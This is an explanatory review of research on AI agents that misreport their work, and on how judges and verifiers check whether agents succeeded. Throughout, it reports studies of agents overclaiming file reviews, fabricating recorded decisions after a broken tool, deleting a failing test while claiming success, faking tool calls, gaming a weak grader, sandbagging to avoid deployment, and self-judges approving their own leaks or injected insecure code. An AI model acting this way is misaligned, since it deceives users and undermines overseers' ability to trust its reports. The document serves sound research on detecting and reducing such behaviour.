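Agents left files untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, because it either made a false claim (409 runs) or did not mention the untouched files (213 runs). Only the false claims are overclaiming in the strict sense. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and claimed to have read them all in full. A report that leaves out the untouched files can still be literally true. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had left 85 of them unopened.

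The researchers had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, and it gave the same answer every time for 91% of the incomplete runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or only failed to mention the missing work. Repetition tests the judge's consistency, not whether a person would agree with it. The underlying list of untouched files doesn't depend on a model.

Each scenario also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The extra misses came from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted an incomplete review let their readers know that more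 checking was needed, though they missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hardest to spot.

Smyth and colleagues then ran six Claude and GPT models again, either requiring or forbidding subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. However, agents disclosed that the review was incomplete in only 12 of the 195 cases, compared with 66 of the 342, so the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users would still have been better off with subagents, because the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

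The remaining gaps may have been harder for the main agent to detect. It may receive only what a subagent sends back, so it could repeat a subagent's false summary without detecting the error.

### Reports in real coding sessions

OverclaimBench tests agents on one demanding type of task. Several studies of ordinary use draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from developers who agreed to log their work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for overselling in about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the research organisation Transluce. Overselling means giving a reasonable user the impression that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the trajectory supports, so it covers both misreported work and unjustified confidence in the result.

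The judge, Claude Opus 5, found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%. The often-quoted rate of about 2% for severe cases applies only to SWE-chat, and the rate across both collections is about 1%. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant, such as fabricating a record, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

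In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken, so the user never saw them and the agent got an empty reply all sixteen times. The agent recorded a specific decision for each question anyway, saved the decisions to a file that later agents would treat as settled, and presented a summary of them to the user.

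In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected SWE-chat cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent then conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven subtypes, with a few claims belonging to more than one.

| Category | What is wrong with the claim | Share of claims |
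|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | A required part is missing | 32.4% |
| | The code does not handle a promised condition | 20.9% |
| | An edit or partial check does not prove that the feature works | 16.5% |
| Misreported observations | Wrong outcome of a check | 6.2% |
| | Wrong account of the agent's actions | 3.8% |
| | Wrong number | 3.2% |
| Faulty explanations | Unproven cause presented as established | 7.4% |
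| | Wrong rule about how something works | 5.0% |
| Misattributed evidence | Work credited to the wrong feature or object | 3.8% |
| | Work credited to the wrong version | 3.5% |
| | Information credited to the wrong source | 0.9% |

Agents made most of these claims after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to a different repository from the one the user's pull request was tracking. Another tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user next tried it.

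Only the subtype about the agent's own actions corresponds directly to overclaiming, and it accounts for 13 of the 339 claims. Overclaiming could still be common, because the collection starts from users' complaints. Users notice when a plugin hangs, but they have little chance of noticing that an agent skipped some files.

To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues annotated a separate random sample of 435 reports without relying on complaints. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). They also tested whether a model could find these claims by comparing the report with the trajectory. When asked only to look for unfaithful claims, GPT-6 Astra flagged 59.7% of them. A structured procedure based on the eleven subtypes flagged 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

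A report can also be accurate but leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that the average final message referred to only 9.4% of the actions in its SWE-chat session. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so most of the omission is ordinary summarising. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a poor warning sign of problems with the code.

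Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether an agent's report resembles its original plan when its actions depart from that plan. They reduced the plan, the actions and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading or editing a file, and measured whether the report matched the plan or the actions more closely. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan. However, part of this trend comes from the measure itself. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the actions, so the report cannot match the plan more closely. The trend is therefore weak evidence that agents report what they planned instead of what they did.

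Their method for counting false claims failed validation. The model that checked claims against the log judged 67% of a sample to be supported, but a human coder accepted only 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
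| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports among all reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Its own sessions with any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

The first two rows use the same data with different denominators. The 80.4% is how often an agent that has skipped files fails to tell the user, not how often reports are misleading overall.

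How often agents overclaim also depends on the task. Smyth and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they required thorough reading of large, scattered collections, because simpler scenarios did not reliably produce overclaiming. They made most of these adjustments using Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Claude models. Their rates show what can happen on long, tedious reviews, but they are weak evidence of how often agents overclaim on small requests, such as fixing one function.

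For SWE-chat, the 2% and 35% figures differ mostly because they use different thresholds. The rubric for severe cases resolves any doubt in the agent's favour, while the broader category includes, for example, a claim that a link is "in the sidebar" of a page the agent couldn't see. The 34.7% and 37.2% figures come from the same collection, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also measure different things, since Zhang's judge could flag any message in a session, even one that the agent later corrected, whereas Yang and colleagues looked at one report per session but also counted faulty technical explanations.

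The sixfold difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions is harder to explain, because the judge and rubric were the same. The users and tasks differed, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling analysis, so those rates reflect an older model more than current ones.

### Lost context, training or concealment

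An agent might misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did. In OverclaimBench, every collection of files fits within the context window of all eight commercial models, so a lack of space cannot explain why those models skipped files. Smyth and colleagues cannot rule out that explanation for the open-weight models. The agent also had access to the record of which files it had opened, except perhaps where subagents did the reading, but it may not have consulted that record before writing its report.

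*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers paused agents at four points in each of 37 programming tasks and asked them about failed attempts, decisions, risks and other details of their work. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A separate model answered 92.7% correctly when it could read the full record, but only 52.0% when it had just the agents' reports. In one run, the agent had discovered that changing a password could crash the site for some users, but its progress reports did not explain when this would happen. The agents could usually retrieve what their reports left out, so lost context is not the main explanation for the omissions, though it could matter more in much longer sessions.

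The explanation Smyth and colleagues discuss most is training. If a grader sees only a convincing final message, or cannot tell finished work from a claim to have finished, training rewards the claim, and admitting a gap may even lower the score. Another possible explanation is that training tasks were easy enough for models to do everything they reported, so they never learned to distinguish doing the work from saying they had done it. Both explanations predict much the same behaviour on a long review, and OverclaimBench was not designed to distinguish them.

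Some evidence suggests that such rewards can produce false reports. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but they still gave misleading reports for 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The training did not prevent misleading reports on this kind of task, though we can't tell how much it helped without comparing them with the same models trained without it.

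Some false statements may come from careless checking that the model mistakes for real checking. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and then certified that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without any. The model may have recognised a standard argument and described that instead of the proof it was given.

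Establishing deliberate concealment requires evidence that the model knew the truth and reported something else. A few trajectories come close to providing it. Zhang quotes a session in which an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the integration tests, with a tick beside the claim. The reasoning shows that the agent knew it had removed the test, but contains no stated intention to mislead. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) provides evidence from a different setting that a model's silence about poor work is not always due to inability.

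Concealment would also undermine the method used in all these studies, because a trajectory can expose a false report only if the agent cannot tamper with it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR that Smyth and colleagues cite.

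### Training a separate honest account

If models misreport because one reward covers both the work and the report on it, separating the two rewards might help. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to do this. After the model answers, it is told to write a confession that lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, judges whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut.

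*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training should reward honest confessions even if the model can fool the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, which a judge can easily verify. If the judge would accept that admission more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

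OpenAI trained a model against a deliberately weak judge on tasks that required sentences of specified lengths. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. This is small-scale but direct evidence that a reward can teach a model to report success falsely. The same weak judge also scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all the violations.

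Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour in a version of GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI puts the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess at 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which it did not misbehave. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

Most of the missed confessions came from confusion. The model misread an ambiguous instruction or did not realise that it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore better suited to exposing misreported work, such as how many files the agent opened, than false success, because an agent that believes its broken patch works does not know there is anything to confess.

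Confessions can also be incomplete. In one test, the model's instructions stated that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but not why. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list while leaving out problems that nobody thought to ask about. The agents in Xu and colleagues' study answered specific questions well without confession training, so a user can already get some of the benefit by asking which files an agent did not open or which tests it did not run.

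The argument that honesty is easier than lying may not hold for more capable models. A judge can easily verify an admission that points to a particular line, but checking a confession that reports no problems can be as hard as checking the original work. OpenAI's training does not require labels showing what the model really did, which makes it easier to apply widely. But without those labels, a model that can predict which false denials the judge will accept could earn the honesty reward by lying.

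## What evidence does a judge need to tell whether an agent succeeded?

A judge can detect an overclaim from the trajectory alone, but often has to check the resulting state to detect a false success, because the action log records only what the agent attempted.

Suppose a user asks an agent to save the note "Dentist, Friday at 4" in a phone app that discards unsaved text. The agent types the text, returns to the home screen without pressing "save", and reports that it has saved the note. The action log contains the typing, a screenshot shows the right words in the editor, and the closing message is consistent with both. But the app's database contains no note. Of these four pieces of evidence, only the database shows whether the agent did what the user asked.

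*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) expresses this condition as a postcondition, a test $C$ applied to the state $S'$ after the action. The action succeeded only if every expected effect is present. For the note,

$$C(S') = [\text{the note exists}] \land [\text{its text} = \text{the requested text}]$$

A check only for existence would accept a blank note or an invoice with the wrong amount, so the check must also cover the contents. A system may take a while to show a change, and a check that runs before the change appears will reject work that succeeded. Someone also has to write the postcondition for each task, since software cannot infer it from the agent's call alone. Many monitoring systems avoid that work by giving a model the transcript and asking whether the agent succeeded.

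### Judging from the transcript

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested how well this works, mainly on 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark with a simulated customer and a database whose final state determines success. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, labeling them false successes if it announced a completed action, honest failures if it admitted failure or handed the customer to a person, and ambiguous if it matched both patterns or neither. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

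| | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The models differed widely. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also see the state and act on it, whereas only the agent could in the other two domains. An agent might make fewer false claims to someone who can check them, but these data can't establish that. There is only one telecom domain, with 15 false successes, and fixing a device differs from changing a booking in many other ways. The agents also succeeded more often at the telecom tasks (89% of runs versus 78%). Some of Advani's word patterns refer to refunds, orders and bookings, so they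 may miss false claims about phones, but even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be only 21%. The difference between domains is probably real, but finding its cause would require running the same tasks with and without the customer's access.

Five models then judged a sample of about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Advani varied what they read and how they were told to check it, but no combination reached an AUROC of 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, scored 0.58 on the full transcript. Adding the task specification, with its list of expected actions, raised its score to 0.63. Removing the agent's closing message instead, and with it the agent's claim of success, helped about as much, raising the score to 0.64. Four of the five judges did better without the closing message, though most of the gains were small.

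Advani concludes that confident closing language sways the judges. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, they rated transcripts with such language 0.27 to 0.36 higher than transcripts in which the agent admitted a problem. Part of that difference is reasonable, since an agent that says it cannot do a task has usually failed. The effect of deleting the closing message is better evidence of its influence on the judges.

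Simple text classifiers that count words and word pairs did much better. After training on labelled transcripts, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. They can't read the database either, but they learn which phrases tend to accompany failure in a particular setting. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.70 or below.

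The comparison also favours the classifiers somewhat, because Advani selected the false successes by their wording but did not select the real successes that way. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since removing the 30 most informative words and phrases barely changed the result. A more striking comparison in the paper is misleading because the two test sets, judging by the reported precision figures, contained very different proportions of false successes. When each method flags 10% of runs for review, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But nearly half of the runs in the judge's set were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the set would have found only about 21% of them.

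Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, using published runs from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. False successes made up 75.8% of a selected subset of 1,879 of the 8,190 runs. The subset included only failed runs in which the agent reported a status, and only agent designs that sometimes reported failure. The judges' best AUROC of 0.54 on these runs is weak evidence of their ability, because every run had failed. A perfect judge would have rejected them all with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

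### Evidence the agent already had

A transcript may lack the evidence needed to judge success, but agents also falsely claim success when they have that evidence. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as setting up a row of dominoes or building a house from blocks. The agents received camera images after each movement but were not told whether they had succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9%.

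The researchers gave a fresh instance of GPT-6 Astra the last images that each agent had received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's, while confirming over 95% of the true ones. In most cases, then, the agent already had the evidence of its failure. It usually made the claim without looking again. In one run, GPT-6 Astra noted that a domino had fallen over and still reported a finished chain. (Whether a judge gains from its fresh context or from being a different model is the subject of the next section.)

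These rates come from 23 of the tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six others because the final image does not show the outcome well. One was to play a tune on a xylophone, which looks the same afterwards whether or not the robot played the right notes. On those six tasks, the judge rejected many successful runs.

Checking each movement was a poor substitute for checking the task, since a robot can place every block where it intended and still build the wrong structure. Automatic checks of whether each grasp and placement had worked agreed with 94.5% of the simulator's records. But adding them left the success rate at 73.3%, and the agent still claimed completion in 13 of its 16 failed runs, compared with 14 without the checks.

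### Which screenshots to show

For agents that use websites, the usual evidence is a series of screenshots, which may show the decisive page only briefly. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 web runs by older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each labelled by experts. None of the 12 model judges tested reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o reading a text description of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. About 27% of the runs had succeeded, so its false positive rate was roughly 14%. The benchmarks' hand-written rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but identified only 55.9% of the successes.

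A screenshot of the final page helped only a little. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% with neither a screenshot nor a text description of the page, and 64.5% with a screenshot. One possible reason is that the last page often does not show the state the task was supposed to change, just as a phone's home screen does not show whether the note exists.

Two popular judges use more evidence. The evaluator built for the WebVoyager benchmark reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the full list of actions. It can therefore miss a detail among many images or accept a false answer. WebJudge ignores the final answer. It extracts key points from the task, scores each screenshot for relevance, and reads the most relevant ones along with the full list of actions.

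*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate judge called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run. An earlier version wrote and scored the criteria in one step and adapted them to what the agent had done. Models also tend to add requirements the user never stated. For a task about finding a concert and songs by the performers, an early list included ticket prices and web links, and the judge failed the agent for omitting them. The verifier marks some criteria as conditional, such as buying ordinary blueberries only if organic ones are unavailable, and ignores those that turn out not to apply.

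Next, the verifier scores each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant for each one. It then scores the criteria twice, first from the list of actions alone and then with the screenshots as well. Where the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the verifier relies on the screenshots. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a quality score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had opened was 2.8%.

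A separate step looks for side effects that nobody would anticipate when listing criteria. One agent, asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, also added the part to the shopping cart.

The verifier scores how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned on the applicable criteria $\mathcal{A}$:

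$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points available}_i}$$

The outcome score is a yes/no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that meets a login page it has no password for, and reports this clearly, can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. Merging the two scores would either reward an agent for a task it left undone or penalise it for an obstacle it could not control. The whole procedure requires many model calls, with 65 in a typical run that had 47 screenshots and three criteria.

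For the unsaved note, the verifier might list two criteria, that the note has the right text and that the app has saved it. The screenshot of the editor supports the first. The second needs an image from after the agent left the editor, such as the app's list of notes. If the agent never opened that list, the verifier can't tell from any of the screenshots whether the app saved the note.

### Does the gain come from the method or the model?

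Rosset and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The table shows outcome verdicts on 140 web runs that the company's own experts labelled. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges originally used different models, so a fair comparison has to use the same model for every judge.

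| Underlying model | Judge | Kappa | False positive rate | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 36% | 12% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 0.59 | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

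The Universal Verifier agrees better with people whichever model it uses. But the paper emphasises a fall in the false positive rate from 45% to 1%, and most of that fall comes from the newer model. Switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cuts its rate to 10% with no change in method, while the Universal Verifier still accepts 36% of failures when it runs on GPT-4o. With GPT-5.2, the method's clearest contribution is that it accepts very few failures while rejecting fewer successes than the other judges do, though it still rejects about a third of successes.

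The researchers developed the verifier by testing successive versions on these 140 runs, so its results there are probably somewhat inflated. They also tested it on 106 other runs labelled by outside annotators from the company Browserbase. On those runs, it had a kappa of 0.58 and a false positive rate of 8%, compared with 0.36 and 28% for WebVoyager and 0.31 and 26% for WebJudge, both using GPT-5.2.

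However, the annotators gave these labels after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier's kappa with the labels they gave beforehand was only 0.39, well below the 0.57 between pairs of annotators. For those earlier labels, the paper's conclusion that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other does not hold. After reading the verdict, annotators changed 34 of their individual outcome judgements, 33 of them towards it.

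Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, then saw a cheaper one in the results. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The true agreement probably lies between the two figures. The blind labels do not show how the other two judges would compare.

Human labels can also differ because people apply different standards. An expert on the team rejected eight of 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had marked as successes.

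The choice of judge can change a benchmark's results considerably. Fara-7B, a small web agent, had a success rate of 74.6% under WebVoyager's own evaluator but 37.9% on the same tasks under the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier misses some real successes, so the true rate is probably higher than 37.9%.

### Reading the machine

A judge with access to the machine can look for the note directly. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that runs after the agent finishes. It can open files, query databases and take new screenshots, but it cannot change anything. It first explores the device to learn how the app stores its data, then writes its list of requirements.

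VeriCUA may use what it finds to decide where to look, but only the user's instruction can create a mandatory requirement. For example, if it finds a folder called "Notes", it can search there for the note, but it can't require the note to be in that folder. The Universal Verifier guards against the same mistake differently, by writing its criteria before seeing the run.

The software that runs the checks labels each piece of evidence as attested or asserted, depending on where it came from. Attested evidence is an observation of the state, such as a file's contents or a screenshot taken after the action. Asserted evidence is a record of what the agent intended or claimed, including its final message. A screenshot taken before an action also counts as asserted evidence of that action's result. Asserted evidence can suggest what to check next, but it cannot establish by itself that the agent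 met a requirement. Because the software assigns the labels, the model cannot relabel a claim as an observation.

The verifier then gives each requirement one of three statuses. When it has access to the machine, it marks a requirement MET after one attested reading from a lasting source, such as a file or database, and UNMET after two separate checks contradict it. It marks the rest UNKNOWN. The task succeeds if all mandatory requirements are met and fails if any of them is unmet. Otherwise, the verifier abstains.

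For the unsaved note, the typing action and the closing message are asserted evidence. The screenshot of the editor is attested evidence that the text appeared on the screen, but not that the app stored it. Neither a database query nor a search of the app's files finds a note with that text, so the requirement is unmet. If the verifier could not open the database or any other record of the notes, the status would be unknown.

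Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on OSWorld (desktop computer tasks), AndroidWorld (phone apps) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). They compared it with a single-pass judge and with a script that a model wrote for each task to inspect the machine. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash. An abstention counts as a rejection in the false positive rates.

| | False positive rate, single-pass judge | False positive rate, generated script | False positive rate, VeriCUA | Cases VeriCUA decided | VeriCUA's accuracy on those |
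|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The single-pass judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, so the table does not show how VeriCUA compares with a judge that reads the whole run. The generated scripts are a more informative comparison because they had full access to the machine but still accepted about as many failures as the single-pass judge. They ran once, without exploring the device first, and could query the wrong place. Access to the machine's state is therefore not enough if the judge does not know where the relevant information is stored.

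In one AndroidWorld run, the user asked for a video and the agent recorded three clips. Both other methods accepted the run, but VeriCUA counted the new files and rejected it because the task called for exactly one video.

A further test on AndroidWorld measured how much VeriCUA improves when it can read stored state. When it could inspect only the screen, it decided 45% of cases and recognised 57.6% of successes. Adding file and database reads raised these figures to 82% and 87.9%, while false positives stayed at three. Every additional correct decision relied on a read of stored data. The sample was small, but this is the most direct evidence here that reading state settles cases that cannot be decided from the screen alone.

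### What abstention costs

Abstention makes a low false positive rate easier to achieve, since a judge that always abstained would have a rate of zero. But it also leaves some successes undecided. On OSWorld, VeriCUA recognised 71.3% of successes, compared with 75.0% for the single-pass judge.

The published rates imply that VeriCUA reached a verdict on about 282 of the 361 OSWorld runs. About 32 of those verdicts were wrong, with 28 failures accepted and about four successes rejected. It abstained on the other 79 or so, of which roughly 42 had succeeded and 37 had failed. With such an even split, forcing a verdict on these runs without further evidence would probably have added many errors.

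Sun and colleagues also found that about 18 of the 28 false positives were mistakes by OSWorld's official checker, which had marked successful runs as failures. Without those runs, the false positive rate would be about 5%. The single-pass judge's rate would probably fall too, but the researchers do not report a similar audit of it.

The advantage is smaller when the verifier has only a recording. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same Gemini model and 89.7% for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA scored 70.4%, well above the single call to Gemini (57.0%) but about level with Claude Opus 4.8 (69.7%). It also used several hundred thousand tokens per recording. Searching can find an overlooked frame but can't recover a state that nobody recorded. When a recording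 doesn't settle the question, VeriCUA falls back on the judgement it made before searching, as it did in 23% of the runs on WebArena, another web benchmark.

### One requirement at a time

Besides the right evidence, a judge needs criteria to check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 questions. In each one, the judge is given one explicit criterion and must decide whether a research report or a coding trajectory satisfies it. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of satisfied criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it rejects.

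The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, while people scored 94.5% on the same questions. The best judge of coding trajectories, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, while people scored 90.5%. Both models did far better than the judges did on Advani's transcripts. They are newer, which may account for some of the difference, but the questions are also easier because the criterion is explicit and the text the judge reads contains the evidence.

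In most of the remaining errors, judges either accepted partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion or added conditions that the criterion did not contain. For example, an agent told to keep a rule secret refused to reveal a password-like key, but named the rule as its reason. The judge credited the refusal and overlooked the disclosure.

Asking a judge about several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. On coding trajectories, which averaged 49,400 tokens, all six models tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, was small and mixed. Taking a majority vote over three to five repeated judgements helped, but further votes added little.

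Small errors add up when a judge checks requirements one by one. A judge that recognises each satisfied requirement 90% of the time will accept all five requirements of a successful run only 59% of the time, if its errors are independent. A system that requires every item to pass will therefore reject many successful runs unless it rechecks doubtful items or treats them as unknown.

### When the verdict is dependable

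No experiment has varied all of the relevant conditions together, but the results above support relying on a verdict from a trajectory and environmental feedback when the following hold:

- The judge can read the state that the task was supposed to change. For a note this means the app's stored data, and for a refund it means the customer's account. If the judge has only a recording, the recording must include such a reading.
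- The requirements are explicit enough for two careful people to reach the same answer. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their criteria because they failed this test. One asked for the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date.
- The effects last until the judge looks. A saved file does, but a tune or a brief warning on the screen does not, so the judge needs a record made while it was happening.
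- The evidence comes from after the action, and late enough for the change to appear. If a database takes a minute to update, an empty result after one second should lead to another check, not a rejection.
- The judge may abstain, and someone has decided what happens to the undecided cases. Sending them to a person or gathering more evidence keeps the benefit of abstention, whereas counting them as successes would bring back the errors it was meant to prevent.

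## Is a fresh context or a different model a better judge?

A judge with the right evidence can still misread it, which does the most harm when the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent. Developers who don't want an agent to grade its own work can give the work to the same model in a new conversation, another model of the same family, or a model from a different family. Starting a new conversation takes little effort and removes one measurable bias. A different model can remove more, but only if its mistakes differ from the agent's and it is good enough to follow the work.

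### The same model in a new conversation

In the robot-arm experiment, a fresh instance of GPT-6 Astra caught most of the model's false claims of success, but the researchers also directed it to the final images, so the new conversation was not the only change. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the conversation more directly by keeping the action the same and changing where it appears.

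The experiments used three formats. In the baseline, a user presents an action, such as a code patch, in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the action and rates it in one message. The ten models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, three sizes of GPT-5, and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

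In the coding test, the models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, and the benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. The table gives the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches.

| Format | AUROC | Share of right-wrong pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11% |

The ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of right ones, so the two became harder to tell apart. In a related test, the researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches in which it did. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be the model's own work. The largest shifts came in simulated office tasks, where a Claude Opus model sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a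 new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

In a new conversation, telling the model either that it had written the patch or that another model had usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before it rated the security risk of its patches did not consistently reduce the bias.

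The bias was also much weaker when the model had not written the patch itself. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in Claude's own previous turn. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore miss the bias. However, ratings still shifted noticeably in a set of computer-use scenarios whose actions the rating model had not generated, and some models showed the bias towards other models' work in the tests of code security and ethical stories.

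OpenAI trains its models to write confessions in much the same format, where the model answers and then reports on its answer in the same conversation. The researchers' post about their paper, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, notes that the work on confessions tested models on their own live output. This avoids the mistake but does not remove the bias from the format.

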